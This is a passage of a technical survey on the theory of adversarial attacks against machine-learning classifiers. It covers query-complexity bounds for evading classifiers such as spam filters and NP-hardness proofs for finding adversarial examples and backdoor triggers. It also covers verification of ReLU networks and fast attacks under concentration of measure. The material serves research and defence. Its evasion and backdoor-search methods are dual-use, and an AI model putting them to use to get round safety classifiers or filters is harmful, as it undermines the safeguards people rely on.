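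Suppose the blocked set is convex and the cost is the ℓ₁ distance from the attacker's preferred input. With D features, the ℓ₁ ball around that input has only 2D corners, each differing from the input in one feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, it must also block the rest of the ball, because the blocked set is convex and every other point in the ball lies between corners. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evading input at that cost. Either way, the attacker learns whether the minimum cost is above or below the ball's radius and can narrow the range.

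If there are 100 features and the attacker knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,000, ten rounds of at most 200 queries each are enough to find an input whose cost is within 1% of the minimum. No method can guarantee this with fewer than 100 queries. Frozen features shorten the search because the attacker skips their corners.

The attacker learns much less from the same 200 corners about the straight-line distance, ℓ₂. If the corners are at distance 1, the largest ℓ₂ ball that fits inside their convex hull has a radius of 1/√100 = 0.1. When the classifier blocks them all, the attacker learns only that the minimum cost is above 0.1. Adding more query points raises this bound very slowly. Nelson and colleagues prove a formula for the number of queries needed. With 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum cost can take at least 2 × 10³⁷ queries, unless the attacker already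 knows the cost that closely. Getting within a factor of two can take 1.3 million. For any fixed accuracy, the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

If the accepted set is convex instead, finding its nearest point is a standard optimisation problem. The attacker estimates the set's centre with a random walk inside it, then cuts the set through that point and discards the part that cannot contain a closer input. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the volume. The search takes about D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 10¹⁰ for 100 features.

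| Cost | Blocked set is convex | Accepted set is convex |
|---|---|---|
| ℓₚ with p < 1 | polynomial | hard in general |
| ℓ₁ | polynomial | polynomial, with random sampling |
| ℓₚ with p > 1 | exponential for close approximations | polynomial, with random sampling |

These results assume that the attacker can query any point in feature space. But a spammer has to write an actual email with the required features, which may be difficult or impossible.

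### An attacker who knows everything except the training data

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) gives the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the input distribution, the true labels and the training algorithm, but no knowledge of the training examples or any random choices the algorithm made.

The attacker makes q queries, each with a yes-or-no answer, and then commits to a map that moves each input by at most b. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker's map achieves at least half the adversarial risk, with probability at least 99% over the choice of training set. For example, if an unbounded white-box adversary could succeed on 60% of inputs, this attacker must succeed on at least 30%. The training set is kept secret from the attacker. If the attacker knew it and the learning algorithm used no randomness, the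 definition would be trivial, because the attacker could train an identical copy of the classifier and would need no queries.

The lower bound depends on how unpredictable the classifier is. Let P be the highest probability, over random training sets, with which a single fixed map reaches half the adversarial risk. An attacker who succeeds with probability 1 − κ needs at least log₂((1 − κ)/P) queries.

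To prove this, Głuch and Urbanke represent the attack as a tree that branches at each answer. With q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q paths, so the attacker chooses between at most 2^q maps. Each map works with probability at most P, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most 2^q·P, which must be at least 1 − κ. For example, if no map works on more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, an attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time. Głuch and Urbanke state the argument in terms of entropy, which measures how many yes-or-no questions it takes on average to identify a random outcome.

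Because of the logarithm, a large bound requires an extremely small P. Głuch and Urbanke find such a P for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. They put the two classes on parallel line segments of length m, a distance z apart, and draw about 2m training examples. Errors occur mostly where one segment has a long gap between examples, because the nearest example may then lie on the other segment. Gaps far from each other are almost independent, so the chance that one fixed map suits nearly all the gaps shrinks exponentially with m.

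An attacker with budget z/10 needs a number of queries at least proportional to m, provided z is not too small. This bound applies to attackers who must achieve nearly all of the adversarial risk, rather than half. If the training algorithm fitted a straight line to the same data, Głuch and Urbanke expect that two binary searches would find the line, however large m was.

In their other example, one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred at the origin in d dimensions. A quadratic network, whose hidden units square their inputs, separates the two with an ellipsoid. In an earlier experiment with d = 500, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but changes of length 0.18 were enough to cause errors on about half of all inputs.

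Głuch and Urbanke argue that attacking this network takes at least on the order of d queries. The spheres look the same from every direction, so the attacker can't tell in advance which way the ellipsoid will bulge. But they prove the bound only for a simplified model in which the error region is a single cap at a random position, and separately for attackers who must achieve nearly all of the adversarial risk. They conjecture that the trained network is at least as hard to attack. They expect about d² queries to be enough, since it takes roughly that many numbers to describe an ellipsoid.

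They also prove a lower bound on the number of queries that grows with the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the classifier has error rate δ and adversarial risk η, and training produces a classifier that misclassifies any given input within the attacker's reach with probability at most Cδ. The attacker then needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. For an error rate of one in a million, an adversarial risk of 50% and C = 10, this comes to 15 queries, a requirement that would hardly hinder an attacker.

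These bounds all apply to an attacker who commits in advance to a map for every input. In the attack game, the adversary sees x first and can concentrate its queries around x. Even if the whole distribution requires a large total number of queries, that doesn't rule out an attack that needs only a few queries per input.

### What each answer is worth

Later papers also consider how much information each answer gives the attacker. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack a language model, which is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks. Image classifiers also help attackers when they return scores as well as labels. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) studies a defence against attackers who see these scores and have a limited number of queries.

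The usual statistics on a classifier's replies may not be enough to predict how many queries an attack needs. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) study the search for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model output a chosen label. They construct two families of H possible models. Each trigger has the same success rates in both families, and each query has the same distribution of replies when the model is chosen at random. Yet finding a working trigger takes on the order of log H queries in one family and H in the other, because successive replies rule out candidates faster in the first. With 1,000 possible models, that is roughly 10 queries versus 1,000.

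### Attackers who never miss

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) defines a perfect adversary as one that receives a set of inputs and returns an adversarial example for every input that has one. The number of queries needed to check for adversarial examples again depends on the shape of the perturbation ball. For linear classifiers in the plane, querying an input and the four corners of its ℓ₁ ball shows whether the label can change. Under ℓ₂, no fixed number of queries gives a reliable estimate of how many inputs are vulnerable, because the decision line may cut off a very thin sliver of the disc. If queries may go up to 1% beyond the perturbation budget, the corners of a regular 23-sided polygon around the disc are enough.

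A perfect adversary that needs few queries would also help the defender, because it would reduce robust training to ordinary training on a larger set. Suppose the adversary makes a constant number of queries per input, all within the permitted changes, and some classifier in the family is perfectly robust. The defender can add the inputs the adversary would query to the training set, each with the label of the original it came from. A classifier that fits this larger set gives the adversary the same answers as the robust one would, so the adversary finds no successful attack.

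Ashtiani and colleagues turn this into a theorem for families of classifiers with a proper compression scheme, which can rebuild a suitable classifier from a small part of the training set. Learning requires at most on the order of t·log²t training examples, where t = V/ε². Here ε is the permitted error under attack, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way.

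If robust learning needs far more examples than this, no such adversary exists. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that the extra difficulty of robust learning may therefore not matter against limited attackers. That seems too hopeful, because the theorem doesn't exclude an adversary that finds nine out of ten adversarial examples, which would still concern most defenders.

### Few queries, or little time

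An attacker who runs in polynomial time can make only polynomially many queries, because each query takes at least one step. A proof that an attack needs exponentially many queries therefore rules out every efficient black-box attacker, without assuming that P ≠ NP. Nelson and colleagues proved such a bound for ℓ₂, although it concerns the worst case and attackers who must find a near-minimal perturbation. Etesami and colleagues proved another for attackers who must choose all their queries in advance. Głuch and Urbanke's bounds are much too small to rule out efficient attackers, who can make m or d queries.

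A query limit does not constrain an attacker with white-box access. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that accepts exactly two of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits. The attacker knows one of them but would prefer the other. Each failed query eliminates only one candidate, so with n = 100 the search can take about 10³⁰ queries, however fast the attacker's computer is. But a short formula describes the filter, and an attacker who can read it finds both strings immediately.

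An attacker can also have all the information it needs but lack the time to use it. Lowd and Meek prove that even when an attacker knows every weight of a linear filter on bits, deciding whether a particular feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. For example, a filter with weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5 might block an input when the total exceeds 14. The last feature matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 14, which 5 and 9 do. If the threshold were 13, the last feature would never matter, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 13. No known method solves this problem efficiently for all sets of weights with many digits. Further queries wouldn't help, because the attacker can already compute the filter's answer to any query.

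## 2016 to 2026: the worst case is NP-complete

Lowd and Meek proved that even an attacker who knows every weight of a linear filter faces a hard computation in deciding whether a particular feature ever matters. Attackers usually ask instead whether a small change can flip the label, and for a linear filter on bits they can answer that by sorting the bits by how much flipping each one changes the score. Between 2016 and 2026, researchers proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer this second question for tree ensembles or neural networks in general, unless P = NP.

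Most of the proofs start from a puzzle called 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula such as

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ c),

where each variable is true or false, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and the three entries in a clause, such as ¬a, are its literals. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. This one is, because making c true is enough.

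3-SAT is NP-complete. A researcher can prove that attacking some kind of classifier is NP-hard by giving a quick way to translate any 3-SAT formula into a classifier, an input and a budget, so that an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast attack that worked on every such classifier would solve 3-SAT quickly.

### One tree per clause

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to an input, such as x₁ > 0.5, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and uses the sign of the total as the label. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015; presented at a conference in 2016) translates a formula with m clauses into m trees. Each tree tests the three variables in its clause and outputs −m if the clause is false and +1 if it is true.

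An input that makes all 13 clauses true scores 13. If any clause is false, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore means solving the formula.

The proof doesn't involve distance, so the problem is hard even for an attacker who can change the input by any amount. But a real attacker usually already has an example with the other label, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did, and can then answer this question without any search. Later proofs avoid this weakness by requiring the example to lie in the ball around x, so one from far away doesn't help.

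### ReLU networks, and a flaw in the first proof

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied whether any input to a network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of b fit this form. The input constraints keep each coordinate within b of its original value, and the output constraint requires some other label to score higher than the original one.

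Their translation from 3-SAT computes each clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where the q's are the values of its literals and the negation of a variable x has the value 1 − x. The result is 0 if every literal is 0, and 1 if at least one literal is 1. The clause values therefore add up to the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true.

This works when every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between. Katz and colleagues tried to rule these out with an extra component, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), whose output had to lie between 0 and a small number ε. They believed that only values within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that values in the middle, such as x = 0.5, also pass because they make both terms zero.

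The mistake breaks the proof. Setting every variable to 0.5 makes every literal 0.5 and every clause 1 − max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 1, so every formula would appear satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty component with max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5), which is the distance from x to 0.5 and equals 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also corrected the component in a follow-up paper.

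Sälzer and Lange found a second gap, in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had offered the input as the short proof of a "yes" answer, without showing that a suitable input could be written with a polynomial number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on, meaning which ones receive a positive number. With that list fixed, every unit's output is a linear function of the input, so linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time or show that there is none.

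The same idea gives an exact attack, which tries every on-off pattern. With 10 ReLUs this takes at most 1,024 linear programs, and for any fixed number of ReLUs it takes polynomial time. With 300 ReLUs there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, splits a ReLU into on and off cases only when necessary, and in their tests it needed far fewer splits than the worst case.

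One test of the verifier Reluplex used a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no adversarial example lay within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) to prove the same for a distance of 0.1. Within a larger ball, more ReLUs can be either on or off, so there are more cases to rule out.

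### Settling for a nearly smallest change

An attacker may not need the smallest possible change, so the hardness of finding it would hardly matter if a fast algorithm could always come within 10% of the minimum size. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee anything close to this for the ℓ₁ distance.

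The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element. The network has one input bit per set and one hidden unit per element. An element's unit turns on when at least one chosen set contains it, and the output turns on when every unit is on. Suppose the elements are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}. Starting from the input (0, 0, 0), flipping the bits for A and C turns on all four units, while no single flip does. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is therefore 2, the size of the smallest cover.

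Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard even to approximate, and this translation shows that the minimum distance is too. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of that distance within a factor of 0.99·ln n on every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. The simple version of the proof covers binary inputs under Hamming distance, and a longer version covers real-valued inputs under ℓ₁. The limit also applies to defenders, because if a method always certified a safe distance within a factor of 9 of the true minimum, multiplying its result by 9 would give an upper estimate with the same guarantee.

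Fast methods did much better than this limit suggests on the networks that Weng and colleagues tested. The team replaced each ReLU that could be either on or off with one straight line above it and one below, which gives a certified safe distance without case-splitting. On small networks, the exact minimum distance that Reluplex found was two to three times the certified distance, and the team's method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. The method isn't guaranteed to come that close on other networks.

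### Small networks are hard too

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the first version of Sälzer and Lange's work, shows that the problem stays NP-hard with a single layer of ReLUs. The network adds up the distance of each of its n inputs from ½, then subtracts a penalty for each false clause. The distances add up to at most n/2, and reach that maximum only when every input is 0 or 1, so the total can equal n/2 only if this holds and no clause is false.

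Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is still NP-hard when every weight and constant in the network is one of three values: zero, one chosen positive number and one chosen negative number. Compressing a network to very coarse weights therefore doesn't guarantee that attacks on it become easy to compute.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is also NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four units in each layer, as long as the number of layers can grow. These networks have only four inputs, but each input is a number between 0 and 1 that can have many digits, so it can store a long string of symbols. If each input has 100 bits, an attacker has about 10¹²⁰ combinations to try.

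Bournez and colleagues prove a similar hardness result for networks of width six that use smooth activation functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid, instead of ReLUs. They allow a small tolerance, so a verifier doesn't have to decide cases that are almost exactly on the boundary.

### Turning a formula into an attack

Katz and colleagues allowed any linear constraints on the output, some of which have little to do with classification. Marro and Lombardi proved NP-completeness for the attack question itself. Their result holds for every ℓₚ distance with p > 0, including ℓ∞, whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label or would accept any wrong label. They assume that every input has a fixed number of bits, as images do, so a proposed x′ is always short enough to check.

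A network from Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, makes this kind of translation easy to follow by hand. It has one input z for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and it uses ReLUs to clamp numbers to the range from 0 to 1. For example, max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) equals t when t is between 0 and 1, but stops at 0 below that range and at 1 above it. The network has three stages:

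1. The literal a gets the value 2(z − ½), clamped to between 0 and 1. The literal ¬a gets 2(½ − z), clamped in the same way.
2. Each clause gets the sum of its three literals, again clamped.
3. The output, or score, is the sum of the clauses.

When every input is 0 or 1, the score is the number of true clauses. When every input is ½, every literal is 0 and so is the score. The formula (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ c) gives these scores:

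| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, a is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and c is worth 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Their sum of 1.2 is clamped to 1 in the first clause, while the second clause gets only the 0.4 from c.

The network becomes a classifier if we label an input 1 when its score is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The attacker starts at the centre, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has label 0, and can move each coordinate by up to 0.5. The ball is therefore the cube from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, including all eight corners. The corner (1, 0, 1) has label 1, so it is an adversarial example.

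For a formula with m clauses, the threshold is m − ½. If the formula is satisfiable, a corner that satisfies it scores m, and the attack succeeds. If it isn't, Wurm shows that using values between 0 and 1 doesn't help the attacker. Suppose each coordinate of an input is rounded to 0 or 1, with ½ going to 0. A literal can have a positive value only if it is true after rounding, so any clause that is false after rounding was already worth 0. The other clauses are worth at most 1 each, so the score is at most the number of clauses that are true after rounding, which is at most m − 1 for an unsatisfiable formula.

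This bound holds outside the cube as well, which makes it easy to switch to other distances. Each corner is an ℓ₂ distance of √n/2 from the centre, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables and an ℓ₂ budget of 5, the attacker can reach every corner, and an adversarial example again exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

A budget of ½ would be very large for an image, but the problem is no easier with a small budget. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, replacing the factor 2 in the first stage with 255/8, or about 32, is enough. A move of 8/255 from the centre then turns a literal on completely, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Marro and Lombardi's own proof also places the search as close to the centre as the budget requires.

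### Freezing some of the coordinates

If some coordinates are frozen at 0 or 1 and the others still start at ½, each frozen coordinate fixes the value of its variable. The attacker can then reach the full score exactly when the formula is satisfiable with those values fixed.

With b frozen at 0, the example formula becomes (a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ c), and the attacker gets the full score of 2 by setting c to 1. With both b and c frozen at 0, the formula becomes a ∧ ¬a, which no value of a can satisfy. The first clause adds to the score only when the first coordinate is above ½, and the second only when it is below, so the score never exceeds 1 and the attack fails. It would succeed if either b or c were free.

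If the frozen values already make every clause true, the starting input has label 1 and there is nothing to find. Otherwise, some clause has no true literal among its frozen variables, so it has value 0 at the starting input, and the starting label is 0.

Freezing coordinates thus leaves a smaller 3-SAT problem. If only 20 of 1,000 variables remain free, the attacker can quickly try every corner, which is enough for this network. If half of the variables remain free, no matter how many variables there are in total, the problem is still NP-hard.

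This works only if the frozen values are 0 or 1. Freezing a coordinate at ½ makes both the variable and its negation contribute nothing, which has the same effect as deleting them from the formula. Freezing b and c at ½ leaves the attacker with a ∧ ¬a again, even though ½ represents neither true nor false.

### Choosing weights that resist every attack

Choosing weights for which no attack works is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if the network must be robust at only one input. Marro and Lombardi prove this by encoding some of a formula's variables as weights, which are set in training, and the rest as changes to the input, which the attacker chooses.

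For example, suppose b and c in the two-clause formula are weights that training can set to 0 or 1, while the attacker controls a. If training sets b and c to 0, the attacker faces a ∧ ¬a and fails, so robust weights exist. If training controls only b, the attacker can set c to 1 and succeed whatever b is, so no robust weights exist. Marro and Lombardi also make the network assign label 0 to the centre whatever the weights are, because training could otherwise achieve robustness by assigning label 1 to every input.

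Checking that every attack on a given set of weights fails is coNP-complete. A machine that could solve any NP problem in one step would find attacks immediately, but it could still need more than polynomial time to choose robust weights, unless the second level of the polynomial hierarchy is no harder than the first. Most complexity theorists expect that it is harder.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this gap helps to explain why attackers have so often broken published defences. As supporting evidence, they point out that "exists, for all" formulas are much harder for logic solvers in practice than ordinary satisfiability. Their explanation is plausible, but their theorem can't establish it. The theorem is about the hardest possible cases, and a defence can also fail because its designers tested it against weak attacks.

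Searching for a backdoor has the same two-step form. The defender wants to know whether some pattern exists that forces a chosen label on every image that carries it. Wurm proves that this problem is also complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when each pixel of the pattern comes from a finite list of values. The proof uses the same network, with the pattern's pixels as the frozen coordinates. So a defender can't find backdoors in general with polynomially many calls to a robustness checker, unless the hierarchy collapses. The proof fails when pixels may take any real value, because a pixel at ½ then counts as neither true nor false. Wurm leaves open whether the search is as hard in that case.

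The complexity changes again if the weights can be any real numbers within given ranges, because weights in successive layers multiply each other and the equations become polynomial instead of linear. Wurm proves that checking whether some choice of weights and input produces a forbidden output is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks with no ReLUs.

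### A defence that attacks its own inputs

The second-level result applies to defences that rely on training alone. Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence called Counter-Attack, which works when the classifier is in use. For each input, it runs an exact attack with budget ε. If the attack finds a different label within ε, Counter-Attack flags the input and gives no label. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

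Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, within distance ε, and the label changes. Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x′ and has a different label. The exact attack on x′ will therefore succeed, and Counter-Attack will flag x′.

For example, suppose a classifier labels numbers below 5 as 0 and all others as 1, and ε = 1. An attacker who moves 4.5 to 5.5 changes the label, but Counter-Attack flags 5.5 because it is within 1 of the boundary. To avoid the flag, the attacker has to move the input past 6.

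An attacker with a budget larger than ε thus has to find a robust mistake, an input that has the wrong label and whose neighbours within ε all have the same wrong label. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, while running the defence only requires solving an NP-hard problem. The attacker therefore has the harder task, at least in the worst case. On the number line the task is still trivial, and they expect it to be easy in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

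Counter-Attack also flags some unaltered inputs, such as 4.5 in the example, because they are within 1 of the boundary. In Garg and colleagues' game, refusing to label an unaltered input counts as an error. By that measure, Counter-Attack gains nothing against an attacker with budget ε, since it refuses exactly the inputs whose label the attacker could have changed. It does replace wrong answers with refusals, which is useful if someone can deal with the flagged inputs. Marro and Lombardi suggest passing them to a person or to a slower, more robust model.

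The defence can use a fast heuristic attack instead of an exact one. Every input it flags is still vulnerable, because the attack has found a nearby input that the classifier labels differently, but the defence will miss some vulnerable inputs.

### Adding random noise to the weights

Hard cases might depend on exact coincidences between weights, which small random noise would destroy. Similarly, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is very slow on some specially built problems but fast on average once those problems are slightly perturbed at random. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, investigated whether noise helps neural network verification in the same way.

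In Soltanalian's model, an opponent chooses a network, and random noise then changes every weight and constant by a typical amount of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. An exact verifier must always either find an input that breaks the specification or prove that none exists. Soltanalian proves that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every network the opponent could choose. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can answer with an error probability of at most one third. Complexity theorists generally assume that BPP does not contain NP.

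Wurm's network might not work with this noise. A satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one can differ by a single clause, or one point of score, while small errors in thousands of weights add up. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger known result, that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

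The network has a single hidden layer, and its highest possible output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. With 1,000 clauses, this is about 333 for a satisfiable formula and at most 300 for a formula in which no more than 900 clauses can be true together. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of about 17 on either side. Soltanalian's bounds imply that the noise shifts the output by at most about 9 on average, even at the input where the shift is largest. The probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e⁻¹²⁵.

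Both the margin and the effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so larger formulas don't weaken the result. The result still concerns networks that an opponent has chosen before the noise is added. Soltanalian says the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### What happens on trained networks

The hard networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles, unlike ordinary image classifiers, so critics can fairly call them contrived. Marro and Lombardi tested how well fast attacks do on ordinary trained networks. They took about 2,300 images from each of two standard sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and trained nine small networks for each set, some of them with defences. For each image and network, they ran seven heuristic attacks and kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found. They then used an exact solver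 to find the true minimum ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example, and published the results as a dataset called UG100.

The heuristics came very close to the true minimum:

| Attack settings | Average overestimate, MNIST | Average overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower and stronger | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Faster | 4.65% | 2.04% |

If the true distance is 0.0300, an overestimate of 4.65% gives about 0.0314. An attacker who relied on the heuristics would miss an existing adversarial example only with a budget between those two numbers. On CIFAR-10, the stronger settings came within 1/255 of the true distance, the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary digital image, for about 98% of images.

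The difference in computing time was far larger. The full experiment with the stronger settings and the exact solver took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one core-hour for each pair of image and network. The faster heuristics took about eight hours on a single desktop computer, or less than a second per pair.

These figures probably make the heuristics look somewhat better than they are. Marro and Lombardi had to leave out the cases in which the exact solver didn't reach a proven minimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and the search is most likely to be hard in those cases. The networks were also tiny, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the ones with standard training classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Still, the results are strong evidence that the NP-completeness of the general problem doesn't make an ordinary network hard to attack.

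NP-hardness does not make a given network safe, because an attacker only needs a method that works on that network. A formula with only two clauses belongs to an NP-complete family of problems, yet it is easy to solve. For some families of classifiers, researchers have proved that a fast attack always works. Those who wanted classifiers that resist efficient attackers on typical inputs had to build them from problems that are hard on average.

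Tree ensembles show that worst-case hardness gives little protection. Kantchelian and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and measured how much an attacker had to change each of 100 test images to get it misclassified. They proved that attacking tree ensembles is NP-hard, but an exact solver still found the smallest change for both of their standard ensembles in acceptable time. Both ensembles misclassified at most 0.25% of unaltered test images, but they were the easiest classifiers to fool under all four distances tested.

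Worst-case hardness is more of an obstacle for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker can accept a change 5% larger than necessary, while a defender who wants a guarantee has to rule out every change within the budget. Developers of verification tools compare their progress at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the latest one, held in Lisbon. The organisers ran all the tools on standard cloud hardware to compare their speed and the size of the problems they could handle. Soltanalian writes that the competitions show continued progress and that the sets of problems differ greatly in difficulty.

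An experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues suggests that a verifier's failure to finish is not a reliable sign of robustness. They retrained one of their tree ensembles on more than 11 million adversarial images, each with at most 28 changed pixels. After retraining, the exact solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, and an attacker had to change more pixels than for any other classifier they tested. But under ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, they found adversarial examples much closer to the original images than those for the ensemble before retraining.

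## 2018 to 2020: fast attacks on independent coordinates

NP-hardness does not settle how well an attacker can do on a random input. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers answered this question for inputs with independent coordinates. If a classifier errs on a non-negligible share of such inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can turn almost any input into a misclassified one by changing on the order of √n of its n coordinates, times a factor that grows slowly as the error rate falls. The result holds for every classifier and every true labelling.

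A product distribution is a distribution with independent coordinates. A sequence of coin flips has one, and so does a table whose columns are unrelated. Each coordinate may take many values, and the coordinates may follow different distributions.

### Most inputs lie close to an error

The attacks grew out of concentration of measure, the fact that in a space with many independent coordinates, any set that isn't extremely improbable lies close to almost every point. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) applied this to the error region of a classifier.

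A short argument shows where √n comes from. Let d(x) be the number of coordinates that must change to move x into the error region, and let m be its average over random inputs. Changing one coordinate of x changes d(x) by at most 1. For any such function of independent coordinates, McDiarmid's inequality says that the probability of falling b or more below the average is at most e^(−2b²/n). Now take b = m. The distance d(x) is 0 exactly when the classifier already errs on x, so the error rate ε is at most e^(−2m²/n). Rearranging gives

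m ≤ √(n·ln(1/ε)/2).

With 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, the average distance from an input to an error is therefore at most 152 changes. If the classifier errs on one input in a million, the bound rises only to 263.

Mahloujifar and colleagues use a related bound by Michel Talagrand, under which at most a fraction e^(−b²/n)/ε of inputs lie more than b changes from the error region. In the same example, 303 changes are enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs.

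Their general theorem covers any space with concentration, including points on a high-dimensional sphere and random permutations. Suppose that, for every set with at least half the probability, all but a fraction smaller than ε of the space lies within distance b of the set. Suppose also that the error region has probability at least ε. If the points more than b away from the error region had at least half the probability, some point of the error region would lie within b of one of them, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the space lies within b of the error region. Applying concentration again to this larger set shows that all but a fraction smaller than ε of the space lies within 2b of the error region.

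For uniformly random bits, Diochnos and colleagues could calculate the worst case exactly, because mathematicians already knew that the sets hardest to get close to are Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with few ones. Among strings of 10,000 bits, about 1% have at most 4,884 ones. This set, the "threshold region", is a useful test for the algorithms that follow. A typical string has 5,000 ones, so it needs about 116 flips to enter the region, and 99% of strings can enter it with at most about 234 flips each.

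### Searching one coordinate at a time

In 2018, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found an efficient attack that reaches these nearby errors in product distributions. The attacker only needs to query the classifier and the true labelling, and draw random inputs.

The attacker goes through the coordinates of x in order and fixes a final value for each. As it goes, it tracks the running chance, which is the probability that the input would end up in the error region if the attacker kept the values chosen so far and drew the remaining coordinates at random. The attacker estimates this probability by generating many random completions and taking the fraction that the classifier gets wrong. The running chance starts at the error rate ε and is either 0 or 1 once every coordinate has its final value.

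For a step size λ, the attacker treats each coordinate as follows:

1. Raise: if some value would increase the running chance by at least λ, use that value.
2. Rescue: otherwise, if the value already in x would reduce the running chance by at least λ, replace it with the best value available.
3. Keep: otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

If a coordinate has many possible values, the attacker tries a random sample of them and picks the best.

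Each coordinate that the attacker keeps moves the running chance by less than λ, and on average these coordinates don't reduce it. Their effects largely cancel out, like the steps of a random walk, so together they rarely move it by much more than λ√n. If this is well below the starting value ε, the running chance is unlikely to fall to 0, and if it doesn't, it must finish at 1. Each replacement raises the running chance by at least λ on average, compared with leaving that coordinate to chance. The total rise can't exceed 1, so the expected number of replacements is at most about 1/λ. For a constant error rate, λ can be a constant divided by √n, so the attack needs on the order of √n changes.

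Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted this method from attacks on coin-tossing protocols, in which n people each send a message and the messages together determine a random bit. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz had shown that an attacker who corrupts about √n of the people can almost fix the bit. But when the messages could be longer than one bit, their attack took exponential time and didn't let the attacker choose which way to push the result. An attacker who wants a classifier to make errors needs that choice, and the new method provides it by letting the attacker look at each coordinate before deciding whether to replace it.

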